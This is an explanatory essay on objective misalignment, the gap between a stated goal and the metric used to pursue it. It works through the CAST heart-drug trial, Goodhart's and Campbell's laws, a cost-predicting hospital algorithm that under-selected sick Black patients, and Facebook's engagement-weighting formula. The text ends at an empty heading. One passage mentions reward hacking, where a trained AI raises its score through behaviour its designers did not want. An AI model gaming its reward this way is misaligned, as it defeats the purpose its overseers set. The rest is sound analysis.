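# Objective misalignment in human-AI systems: when meeting the metric produces unwanted side effects

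## Goals, proxies and side effects

Objective misalignment is a mismatch between what people want from a system and the number they use to guide it. Most organisations rely on such numbers because what they want is slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. A hospital counts infections, a school counts exam passes, and a company with an AI product counts clicks or approving ratings. The number usually tracks the goal fairly well, at least at first. Problems start when people or machines try hard to improve the number, and it improves while something it doesn't measure gets worse.

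Engineers build most modern AI systems by adjusting them to raise a score, so the choice of score matters a great deal. The problem of meeting a metric but causing unwanted side effects is much older than AI, and one of its clearest cases comes from cardiology.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had many ventricular premature beats, in which the heart's lower chambers contract too early, were more likely to die suddenly. In a 1996 review, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, the biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets put the increase in the risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very well.

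Mike Lauer, a senior official at the US National Institutes of Health, retraces the seemingly obvious inference in the agency's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Because the beats signal danger, drugs that remove them should remove the danger. American regulators had approved the drugs only for life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and no follow-up trial had checked whether they saved lives. Fleming and DeMets estimate that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because they were convinced the drugs worked.

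The sceptics still got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres and planned to enrol 4,400, according to its NIH registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

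In an unusual first step, before any randomisation, doctors openly gave patients one of the drugs and adjusted the dose to suppress most of their extra beats, which they tracked with a portable heart recorder. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the required suppression as 80 to 90 percent. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 percent. Only those 1,727 went on to the trial proper, where they were randomly assigned the active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The comparison therefore excluded everyone whose extra beats the drugs had failed to suppress.

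In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial, because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs, and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is 8.3 percent against 3.5 percent. (The first announcement had slightly lower counts, 56 and 22, because the data were not yet complete.) By cause, the deaths fell out like this:

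| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were supposed to prevent the kind of deaths in the top row. The investigators wrote that they did not know how the drugs had killed people.

A doctor at the bedside could have noticed little sign of the harm. Fainting, heart failure, angina and new heart attacks were about as common in patients on the drugs as in those on placebo. Deaths were more common on the drugs, but patients like these die fairly often anyway. The registry entry gives 8 to 15 percent as the share who die in the year after a heart attack. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90 percent of the patients on active drugs were alive at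 one year, compared with 95 percent of those on placebo. Ten deaths in a hundred would have looked ordinary to a physician with no placebo group for comparison.

Moricizine stayed in the trial for two more years, and the evidence against it is more mixed. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing, and the investigators stopped the trial early again in August 1991. For the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) records 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia with moricizine and 42 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. A later review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have stretched the result for the other two drugs to kinds of heart disease that the trial never included.

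### The basic terms

A *stated goal* is what the people running a system say they want from it, which in CAST was fewer sudden deaths after a heart attack. A *proxy* is a quantity people measure in place of a goal that is hard to measure, and here it was the number of premature beats an hour. A *headline metric* is a proxy that managers or the public use to judge whether a system is a success. Before CAST, the headline metric for these drugs was the suppression of premature beats.

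An *omitted quantity* is something that matters to the goal but is not part of the proxy. In CAST, the drugs affected the heart in some way besides suppressing extra beats, and counting those beats could not detect it. A *side effect* is a change that pursuing the headline metric causes but the metric does not record. In CAST, the side effect was the additional deaths. This differs slightly from the medical use of the term, since a drug company may record side effects such as a dry mouth or a rash. Side effects can also be welcome.

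In clinical trials, a proxy is called a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurable result that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines that outcome as "how an individual feels, functions or survives". Researchers use surrogates because trials that rely on them need fewer patients and less time. Many surrogates are reliable. Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths.

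Fleming and DeMets judged surrogates by a two-part test from the statistician Ross Prentice. A surrogate must correlate with the real outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole net effect on that outcome. Premature beats met the first condition but not the second, which is much harder to check because a treatment can affect the patient in ways that nobody intended or knows about. Fleming and DeMets found the same pattern with quinidine, an older drug for a different rhythm disorder. In a pooled analysis of six trials, 50 percent of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25 percent of the others, but mortality was 2.9 percent with quinidine and 0.8 percent without it.

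The regulators' glossary now sorts surrogates by how much evidence supports them. A "validated" surrogate has strong clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit, and it can support a drug's approval by itself. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good rationale but lacks those data. It can support accelerated approval, after which the regulators have required a further trial to confirm the benefit.

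Software companies also run randomised trials, on a huge scale. An *A/B test* randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions.

That logic protects only the quantities that somebody compares. If the CAST investigators had randomised patients the same way but compared only premature beats, they would have reported a success. They found the harm because they compared deaths. A software team can get similar protection by adding a *guardrail metric*, a measure that must not get worse while the team tries to improve the headline metric.

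### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists put the general problem into words in the 1970s, independently and with different worries.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

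The British case shows how such a collapse can happen without bad faith. Research at the Bank in 1970, in which Goodhart took part, had found a fairly stable relationship between money, incomes and interest rates. In 1971 the authorities relaxed direct controls on bank lending, partly because of that finding. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, and within a couple of years the relationship for the broad measure of money had broken down. The old pattern was real, but it depended on a banking system that no longer existed. Steele (1999) centres his reading on this point in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, arguing that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of their time and has little to do with spurious ones.

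Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than the original but claims more, because Goodhart described only a tendency and limited it to statistical regularities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about schools and social programmes, argued that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". That wording, his best known, dates from 1976, but earlier versions go back to 1969. His example was achievement tests. They may be a good guide to what pupils know while teachers aim at general competence, but once teachers aim at the scores, the tests lose their value as a guide and the teaching suffers too.

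Goodhart warns that a correlation observed while nobody was trying to change the measure is weak evidence of what will happen once somebody does. His wording doesn't imply that anyone gets hurt, since an indicator can simply stop being informative. Campbell adds that pressure on a measure damages both the measure and the activity behind it.

Neither law fits CAST perfectly, because both men had in mind people who change their behaviour in response to a target, and heart muscle does not respond to incentives. Goodhart's point about correlation still applies. Frequent premature beats were associated with a higher risk of death, but doctors could infer almost nothing from that about the effect of suppressing them with these drugs.

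### Noise, cheating and honest success

People complain about bad measures in ways that run several different faults together, and the faults need different remedies.

Some measures are merely noisy. A patient's premature heartbeats vary from day to day, so a single recording may give a count that is too high or too low, and taking more recordings helps. Fleming and DeMets note that noise in a surrogate can lead researchers to underestimate a treatment's effect, but it does not make a life-saving drug lethal.

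Other measures fail because people cheat on them. For example, a teacher might correct pupils' answer sheets before handing them in, or a call-centre worker might hang up on difficult callers to lower the average call length. Goodhart noticed that authorities who have announced a target also have a motive to overlook manipulation, so that they can claim success. The usual remedies are audits and penalties.

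People can also meet a measure honestly while something it omits gets worse. Neither an audit of the premature-beat recordings nor a second set of recordings would have revealed a problem. The word "honestly" needs some qualification. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* examines the argument of the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees the arrhythmia drugs as a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests shaped what doctors believed. He may be right about how the belief spread, but the drugs did suppress premature beats, and CAST confirmed this in each patient before randomisation.

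What follows is mainly about systems that meet their metric without cheating but cause unseen damage. In the worst cases, called *proxy failure*, optimisation keeps improving a proxy while the goal it stands for gets worse. This pattern also has a formal mathematical account. The line between honest success and cheating is sometimes unclear. A teacher who drops history to drill the mathematics that will be on the test has broken no rule, but still bears some responsibility for the harm to students' history education.

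The boundary is even less clear in AI. *Reward hacking* is the same problem in a trained AI system. Training raises the score that represents the designers' goal, but does so through behaviour they did not want. If the score was the only instruction the system ever had, it makes little sense to ask whether the system has been honest.

### Where the person stands

In ordinary use, AI systems work alongside people, but much of the writing on reward hacking considers only the system and its score. A *combined human-AI system* consists of people and AI tools whose joint output matters, regardless of who produced each part. For example, if a translator corrects a machine's draft, the customer receives one text and cares whether it is right.

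People can have three roles in such a system, and one is choosing the measure. For example, a help desk manager might judge a chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a call to a human agent. This choice makes a customer who gives up in frustration count the same as one who got an answer, before the chatbot has handled any questions.

A person can also supply the measure. Someone listening to a music app presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a song, and the app adjusts its next suggestions. The listener didn't choose this measure and may not know how the company uses the ratings. Each rating records how the song struck the listener at that moment, but not whether they will later tire of the playlist.

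The remaining place is where a person acts on the tool's output, as when a driver follows a navigation app down a side street. The app may have estimated the travel time accurately, but the driver still decides whether to go past a school at the end of the school day. He can see the children and ignore the route, provided he is still watching the road with that question in mind.

The same person often fills more than one of these roles. In the arrhythmia case, the doctors both chose the measure and acted on it, writing prescriptions based on the recorder's count. Dividing the roles among different people has its own difficulty. The driver sees the school but has no say in what the app minimises, which is up to engineers who are not in the car.

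## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health needs. Participants get a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor, in the hope that closer attention will prevent a crisis. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide whom to consider.

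Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Commercial developers rarely let outsiders see inside their products, but this team had the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the tool reaches 70 million patients a year in the United States.

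### Why the developer chose cost

The stated goal was to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. Nobody can observe this in advance, because it would mean knowing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore look for the patients with the greatest needs, assuming that they will benefit most.

Need is hard to measure too. The developer had to pick a recorded quantity, called the *label*, for the tool to predict, and picked each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

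Predicting cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally use more care, insurers already hold detailed records of what they pay, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The rest of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost, which made that accuracy close to the main metric for the whole field.

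The cost-saving argument is weaker than it looks, though. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the tool used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, to produce a risk score. The developer had deliberately excluded race from the inputs.

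The tool was built to predict cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the tool's cost predictions for racial bias would have passed it.

The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Physical measurements also showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Based on other studies, the researchers estimate that the difference in diabetes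 severity alone corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality, but they did not count deaths among the patients the tool passed over.

Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients. On average, they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Their care also involved less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

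Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every few months and has regular tests. The other can't easily get time off work, lives far from the clinic and goes only when something is wrong. The second person's care costs the insurer less, so a tool that predicts cost correctly gives that person a lower score and a worse chance of getting a nurse who might help.

Poverty accounts for some of the lower spending on Black patients, because difficulties with transport and childcare, and inflexible jobs, can keep even insured people from getting care. The paper also cites evidence that race affects care directly. Black patients trust the health system less, partly because of the Tuskegee study, and doctors perceive them differently, for example in how much pain they can tolerate. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care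 when their doctor was also Black. The hospital's data can't show how much each cause contributed, but lower spending has the same effect on the score whatever its cause.

Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem. In the authors' words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The tool left out illness that did not lead to spending, and the better a model predicts spending, the more consistently it leaves that illness out.

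A simple count of who was selected would also have been misleading, because Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions each compared with 1.2 for white patients. They made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so they might have seemed well represented.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate what the Black share of the selected group would have been without the bias. They took the white patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

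The 46.5 percent figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which no tool can know beforehand, so it describes an ideal rather than anything a hospital achieved. When the researchers trained a real model to predict illness, Black patients made up 26.7 percent of its highest-risk group.

### What the doctors changed

The hospital left part of the decision to doctors. The software automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it showed the patient's primary care doctor information from medical records and insurance claims and prompted the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit. These doctors could examine their patients and knew things about them that insurance claims don't contain.

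The programme enrolled patients in only 1.3 percent of the yearly records, so even a score in the top 3 percent did not guarantee a place. Of those enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. To see how much human judgment had contributed, the researchers simulated a programme that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but picked them at random. That group was 18.3 percent Black. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

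So the actual decisions closed about a tenth of that gap. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors "redress a small part of the algorithm's bias", but this may overstate the effect, because the difference between 19.2 percent and 18.3 percent was not statistically significant in their test. The enrolled patients also had no more active chronic conditions than patients picked at random. They accounted for 3.3 percent of all such conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4 percent for the random group and 6.4 percent for patients picked by predicted health.

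The doctors were only partly responsible for this, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance had lapsed. The records also don't capture everything that influenced a decision. Still, the data give little support to the idea that a clinician reviewing the scores will correct for what they leave out.

### Changing the label

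Before proposing a repair, the researchers tested how much the choice of label mattered. They trained three models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the quantity each one predicted. The table gives the results for patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
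|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive patients and sick patients reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Avoidable cost is a middle case. It still measures money, but it counts the kind of spending that the programmes are best at preventing, and it produced a noticeably different group.

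After finishing the analysis, the authors contacted the manufacturer, which had played no part in the study. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a fix. They kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This result came from the manufacturer's data, not from hospital use. In 2019 the researchers still described adding the improvements to the product as a goal, and they had agreed to keep working on it without pay.

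Adding a second measure often makes a system more complicated without making it better, but it worked here because the new measure recorded illness that cost missed. A patient with four chronic conditions and few bills looked healthy by cost alone, while the new measure identified the patient as sick. A second measure of spending, such as what the patient paid at the pharmacy, would probably have repeated the original error, since people who have trouble getting to a doctor also fill fewer prescriptions.

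The two measures also gave similar results for most patients, so the developer could add health to the index without losing much of its ability to find expensive patients. Keeping cost in the index made some sense because the programmes' sponsors cared about money and because spending partly reflects severity, while a count of conditions treats mild and severe asthma as equal.

### Later audits and objections

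The problem extended beyond one hospital. The manufacturer reproduced the finding about the scores nationally, although the study examined doctors' decisions at only one academic medical centre. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the findings as resting on a single algorithm at one centre, which is a fair caution about the doctors' decisions but understates the evidence about the scores. In the same year, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) provided independent evidence from a nationally representative survey. Models that predicted high spending from the survey data had a similar bias, and simple corrections reduced it significantly.

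A more recent re-audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), isolates the effect of the label by comparing two models that are identical except that one learned to predict cost and the other the number of conditions. The cost model was inaccurate for the same kinds of patients as the commercial score. The model that predicted conditions had an average error within a quarter of a condition in every group the audit singled out. The commercial score's estimates of illness were also too close to the average, which an overall check did not detect because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

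Counting conditions can also miss illness, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) explains that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health, so a diabetes label based on diagnoses misses more of their cases. The paper's solution is to add blood test results from a survey that tested everyone. Hospitals rarely have such data, since they mostly test the people who come in. If the manufacturer's data also missed more illness among Black patients, the true excess after the repair was larger than 7,758.

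Some developers would reply that they do want to predict cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) accepts this as a legitimate aim and suggests building a fairness requirement into the training objective. Obermeyer and colleagues considered such techniques unnecessary for this tool because a better label removed most of the bias. The two positions are compatible, because an insurer setting aside money for next year's bills needs to predict cost, while a hospital allocating nurses' time needs to predict illness.

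People also disagree about whether these tools should use race as an input. This algorithm left it out and was still biased. In a later guide for organisations, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues write that bias from tools "aimed at the wrong target" is far more common than the other kind they describe, and that a tool with a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. With the right label, they write, including race might even improve the predictions. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the guide and goes further, arguing that anyone who wants to drop race from medical risk assessments must show that the social benefit outweighs the harm to patient care.

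Auditors have started to ask whether a model's prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, a question included in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. The question matters because cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues. Routine numerical checks are less developed. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there is no agreed method for testing whether a tool already in use will worsen disparities.

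### The rules in 2026

When the study appeared, no federal rule dealt specifically with bias in such tools. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) now bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". It was issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The ban on discriminating through these tools took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, and covers anything from software to a paper flowchart. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* lists assessing health status and recommending disease management among the uses the rule addresses, so the rule seems to apply to a tool that picks patients for extra care.

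The rule also requires hospitals to look for risky tools, but that duty depends on a tool's inputs, as Plainstamp's *HHS Section 1557 (Patient Care Decision Support Tools)* explains. That duty fits the 2019 case poorly because the software used age and sex but not race, and the problem was what it predicted.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the 2024 rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) told hospitals in a notice that the core protections remained in effect.

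A change in July 2026 may matter more. HHS (2026) announced that it was ending "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Its regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately and that the department did not invite public comment first. HHS presents it as a return to equal protection for all. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, objected to a similar Justice Department rule, arguing that it would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to find and remedy.

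The cost algorithm had a discriminatory effect that nobody appears to have intended. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain how far the 2024 rule can still apply to a tool like this one.

ASTP/ONC, the federal office that certifies health software, has also proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to stop requiring developers to disclose AI "model cards", which describe how a tool works and how its developer tested it. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office says the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that deregulation saves developers money but leaves health systems to vet AI tools themselves. Vetting the cost algorithm took a research team with access to the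 scores, the insurance claims and the patients' laboratory results.

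## Facebook's weighted score for meaningful interactions

The hospital tool improved when its developer added a second measure. Facebook's News Feed, the personalised list of posts people see when they open the app, used a score with many more parts, but the score still left out something important.

In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to how it ranked posts in the feed. Mosseri (2018), the company's head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that posts that started conversations would rank higher, and that friends and family would take priority over publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

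The company also had a less public reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two aims are compatible, since people who enjoy talking to their friends on an app will probably come back to it, but hostile arguments also produce many comments.

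### The formula

Facebook called its new headline metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Each kind of response to a post earned a fixed number of points, and MSI was the total. Teams judged their own success by this metric, and the feed favoured posts that the software predicted would raise it.

The weights became public through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Her lawyers disclosed internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and gave redacted copies to Congress, where news organisations obtained them. The Journal's report is also in the record of a House of Representatives hearing of December 2021. The documents are good evidence of what employees measured and believed. But the claims of harm in the documents and the article are allegations rather than legal findings, because neither disclosure to a regulator nor inclusion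 in a hearing record involves a ruling.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the weights from an internal note of 21 December 2017, which set them for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. To be significant, a comment needed at least five different words or word-like units, while a message or reshare could also qualify with a photo or video. (The two news reports differ on event invitations. CNN gives 15 points for an RSVP, while the Journal lists a reply to an invitation at 5 points and a significant RSVP at 30.)

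Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

In an invented example, Post A is a photo of a new puppy that many people like and a few comment on. Post B is a provocative remark about immigration that fewer people respond to but that starts a long argument.

| Response | Points each | Post A | Post B |
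|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 400 likes = 400 | 60 likes = 60 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 20 "love" = 100 | 40 "angry" = 200 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none = 0 | 10 reshares = 50 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 8 comments = 240 | 50 comments = 1,500 |
| Total | | 740 | 1,810 |

Post B scores more than twice as much as Post A, although it drew only 160 responses to Post A's 428. Its whole lead comes from comments, which are worth 30 points each. Without them, Post A would lead by 500 to 310. If a comment were worth 4 points, Post A would still lead by 532 to 510, but at 5 points Post B would lead by 560 to 540, even though the posts and their readers were the same.

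The closeness multiplier can also change which post ranks higher. Suppose all of Post A's responses come from friends and count in full. If Post B's responses come from fellow group members, its score drops to 905 and it still ranks above Post A, but if they come from strangers, its score drops to 543 and it ranks below it. The formula therefore gave some protection against quarrels between strangers but none against quarrels between friends, and a comment added the same 30 points whether it was sympathetic or insulting.

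The real system was much more complicated. It used more than 10,000 signals to predict how each user would respond to each post, according to the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The sum in the table leaves out the prediction step but keeps the effect of the weights.

### Where the weights came from

Facebook had little more than a month to do research before it chose the numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who was responding than about the type of response, which supported the closeness multiplier.

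Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The formula therefore also reflected the company's other aim of getting people to post more. A comment could get a high weight because it encouraged its recipient to post again, whether or not anyone found the exchange meaningful.

The formula did not always match the survey results. Many people placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as a conversation between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave 30 points to a reshare with enough text. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the documents contain no mention of questions about the content of the posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had drawn on a significant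 amount of research and had tested three versions on some of its users before the launch.

### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. The effect on time spent on Facebook is less clear. The Journal reports that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose.

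Users' opinions were less encouraging. When data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting attention. Peretti had a business interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. Facebook's researchers looked into his complaint and found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. They saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation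 doesn't show that Facebook's formula was the cause, since upsetting news might attract both clicks and angry comments under any formula.

Political parties said they had changed their behaviour. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 percent because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they may prefer to blame Facebook for their tone. Still, the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the parties were admitting something unflattering.

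An outside firm, Constella Intelligence, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The algorithm's share of that increase would be hard to separate from the effect of the clashes.

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to reshares, where they found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common. They focused on a part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests on posts about politics and health, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

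Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In effect, a remedy for the headline metric's side effects could not materially reduce that metric.

Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts directly, often by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and those would still appear at the top of anybody's feed after being halved.

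### The angry reaction

The best-documented repair was to the weight Facebook gave emoji reactions. Facebook introduced these reactions in 2016 and from 2017 counted each one as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. One employee warned that this might favour controversial posts.

People used the angry reaction to mean different things. Someone might click it to share a friend's outrage at a flood or to object to the post itself. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public comment that the reaction was a way to show dislike, but the algorithm would respond to it by showing more posts of that kind.

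By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus trace the weight as it came down:

| When | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook delayed partly on principle. Managers were uneasy about ranking human emotions, so the company gave every reaction the same weight until the last step. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on posts that make people angry. In 2019, the company rejected a proposal to treat reactions differently. Publicity also played a role. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to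 defend.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall, despite fears that it would. Facebook adjusted other weights in the same period, including a higher weight for "love" and none for single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not fully explain these results.

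The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that press coverage was incomplete because "love" had the same fivefold weight as "angry". People clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry", so love added roughly 25 times as many points to the system. This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook singled out anger for promotion. It is a weaker reply to the staff's finding, which was about which posts received the angry clicks, because a small number of points can matter a lot if they are concentrated on the worst posts.

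Removing the weight on angry reactions would also have left the order of the two invented posts unchanged. Post B would lose 200 points but still score higher, by 1,610 to 740, because an angry comment would still add 30 points.

### Facebook's reply

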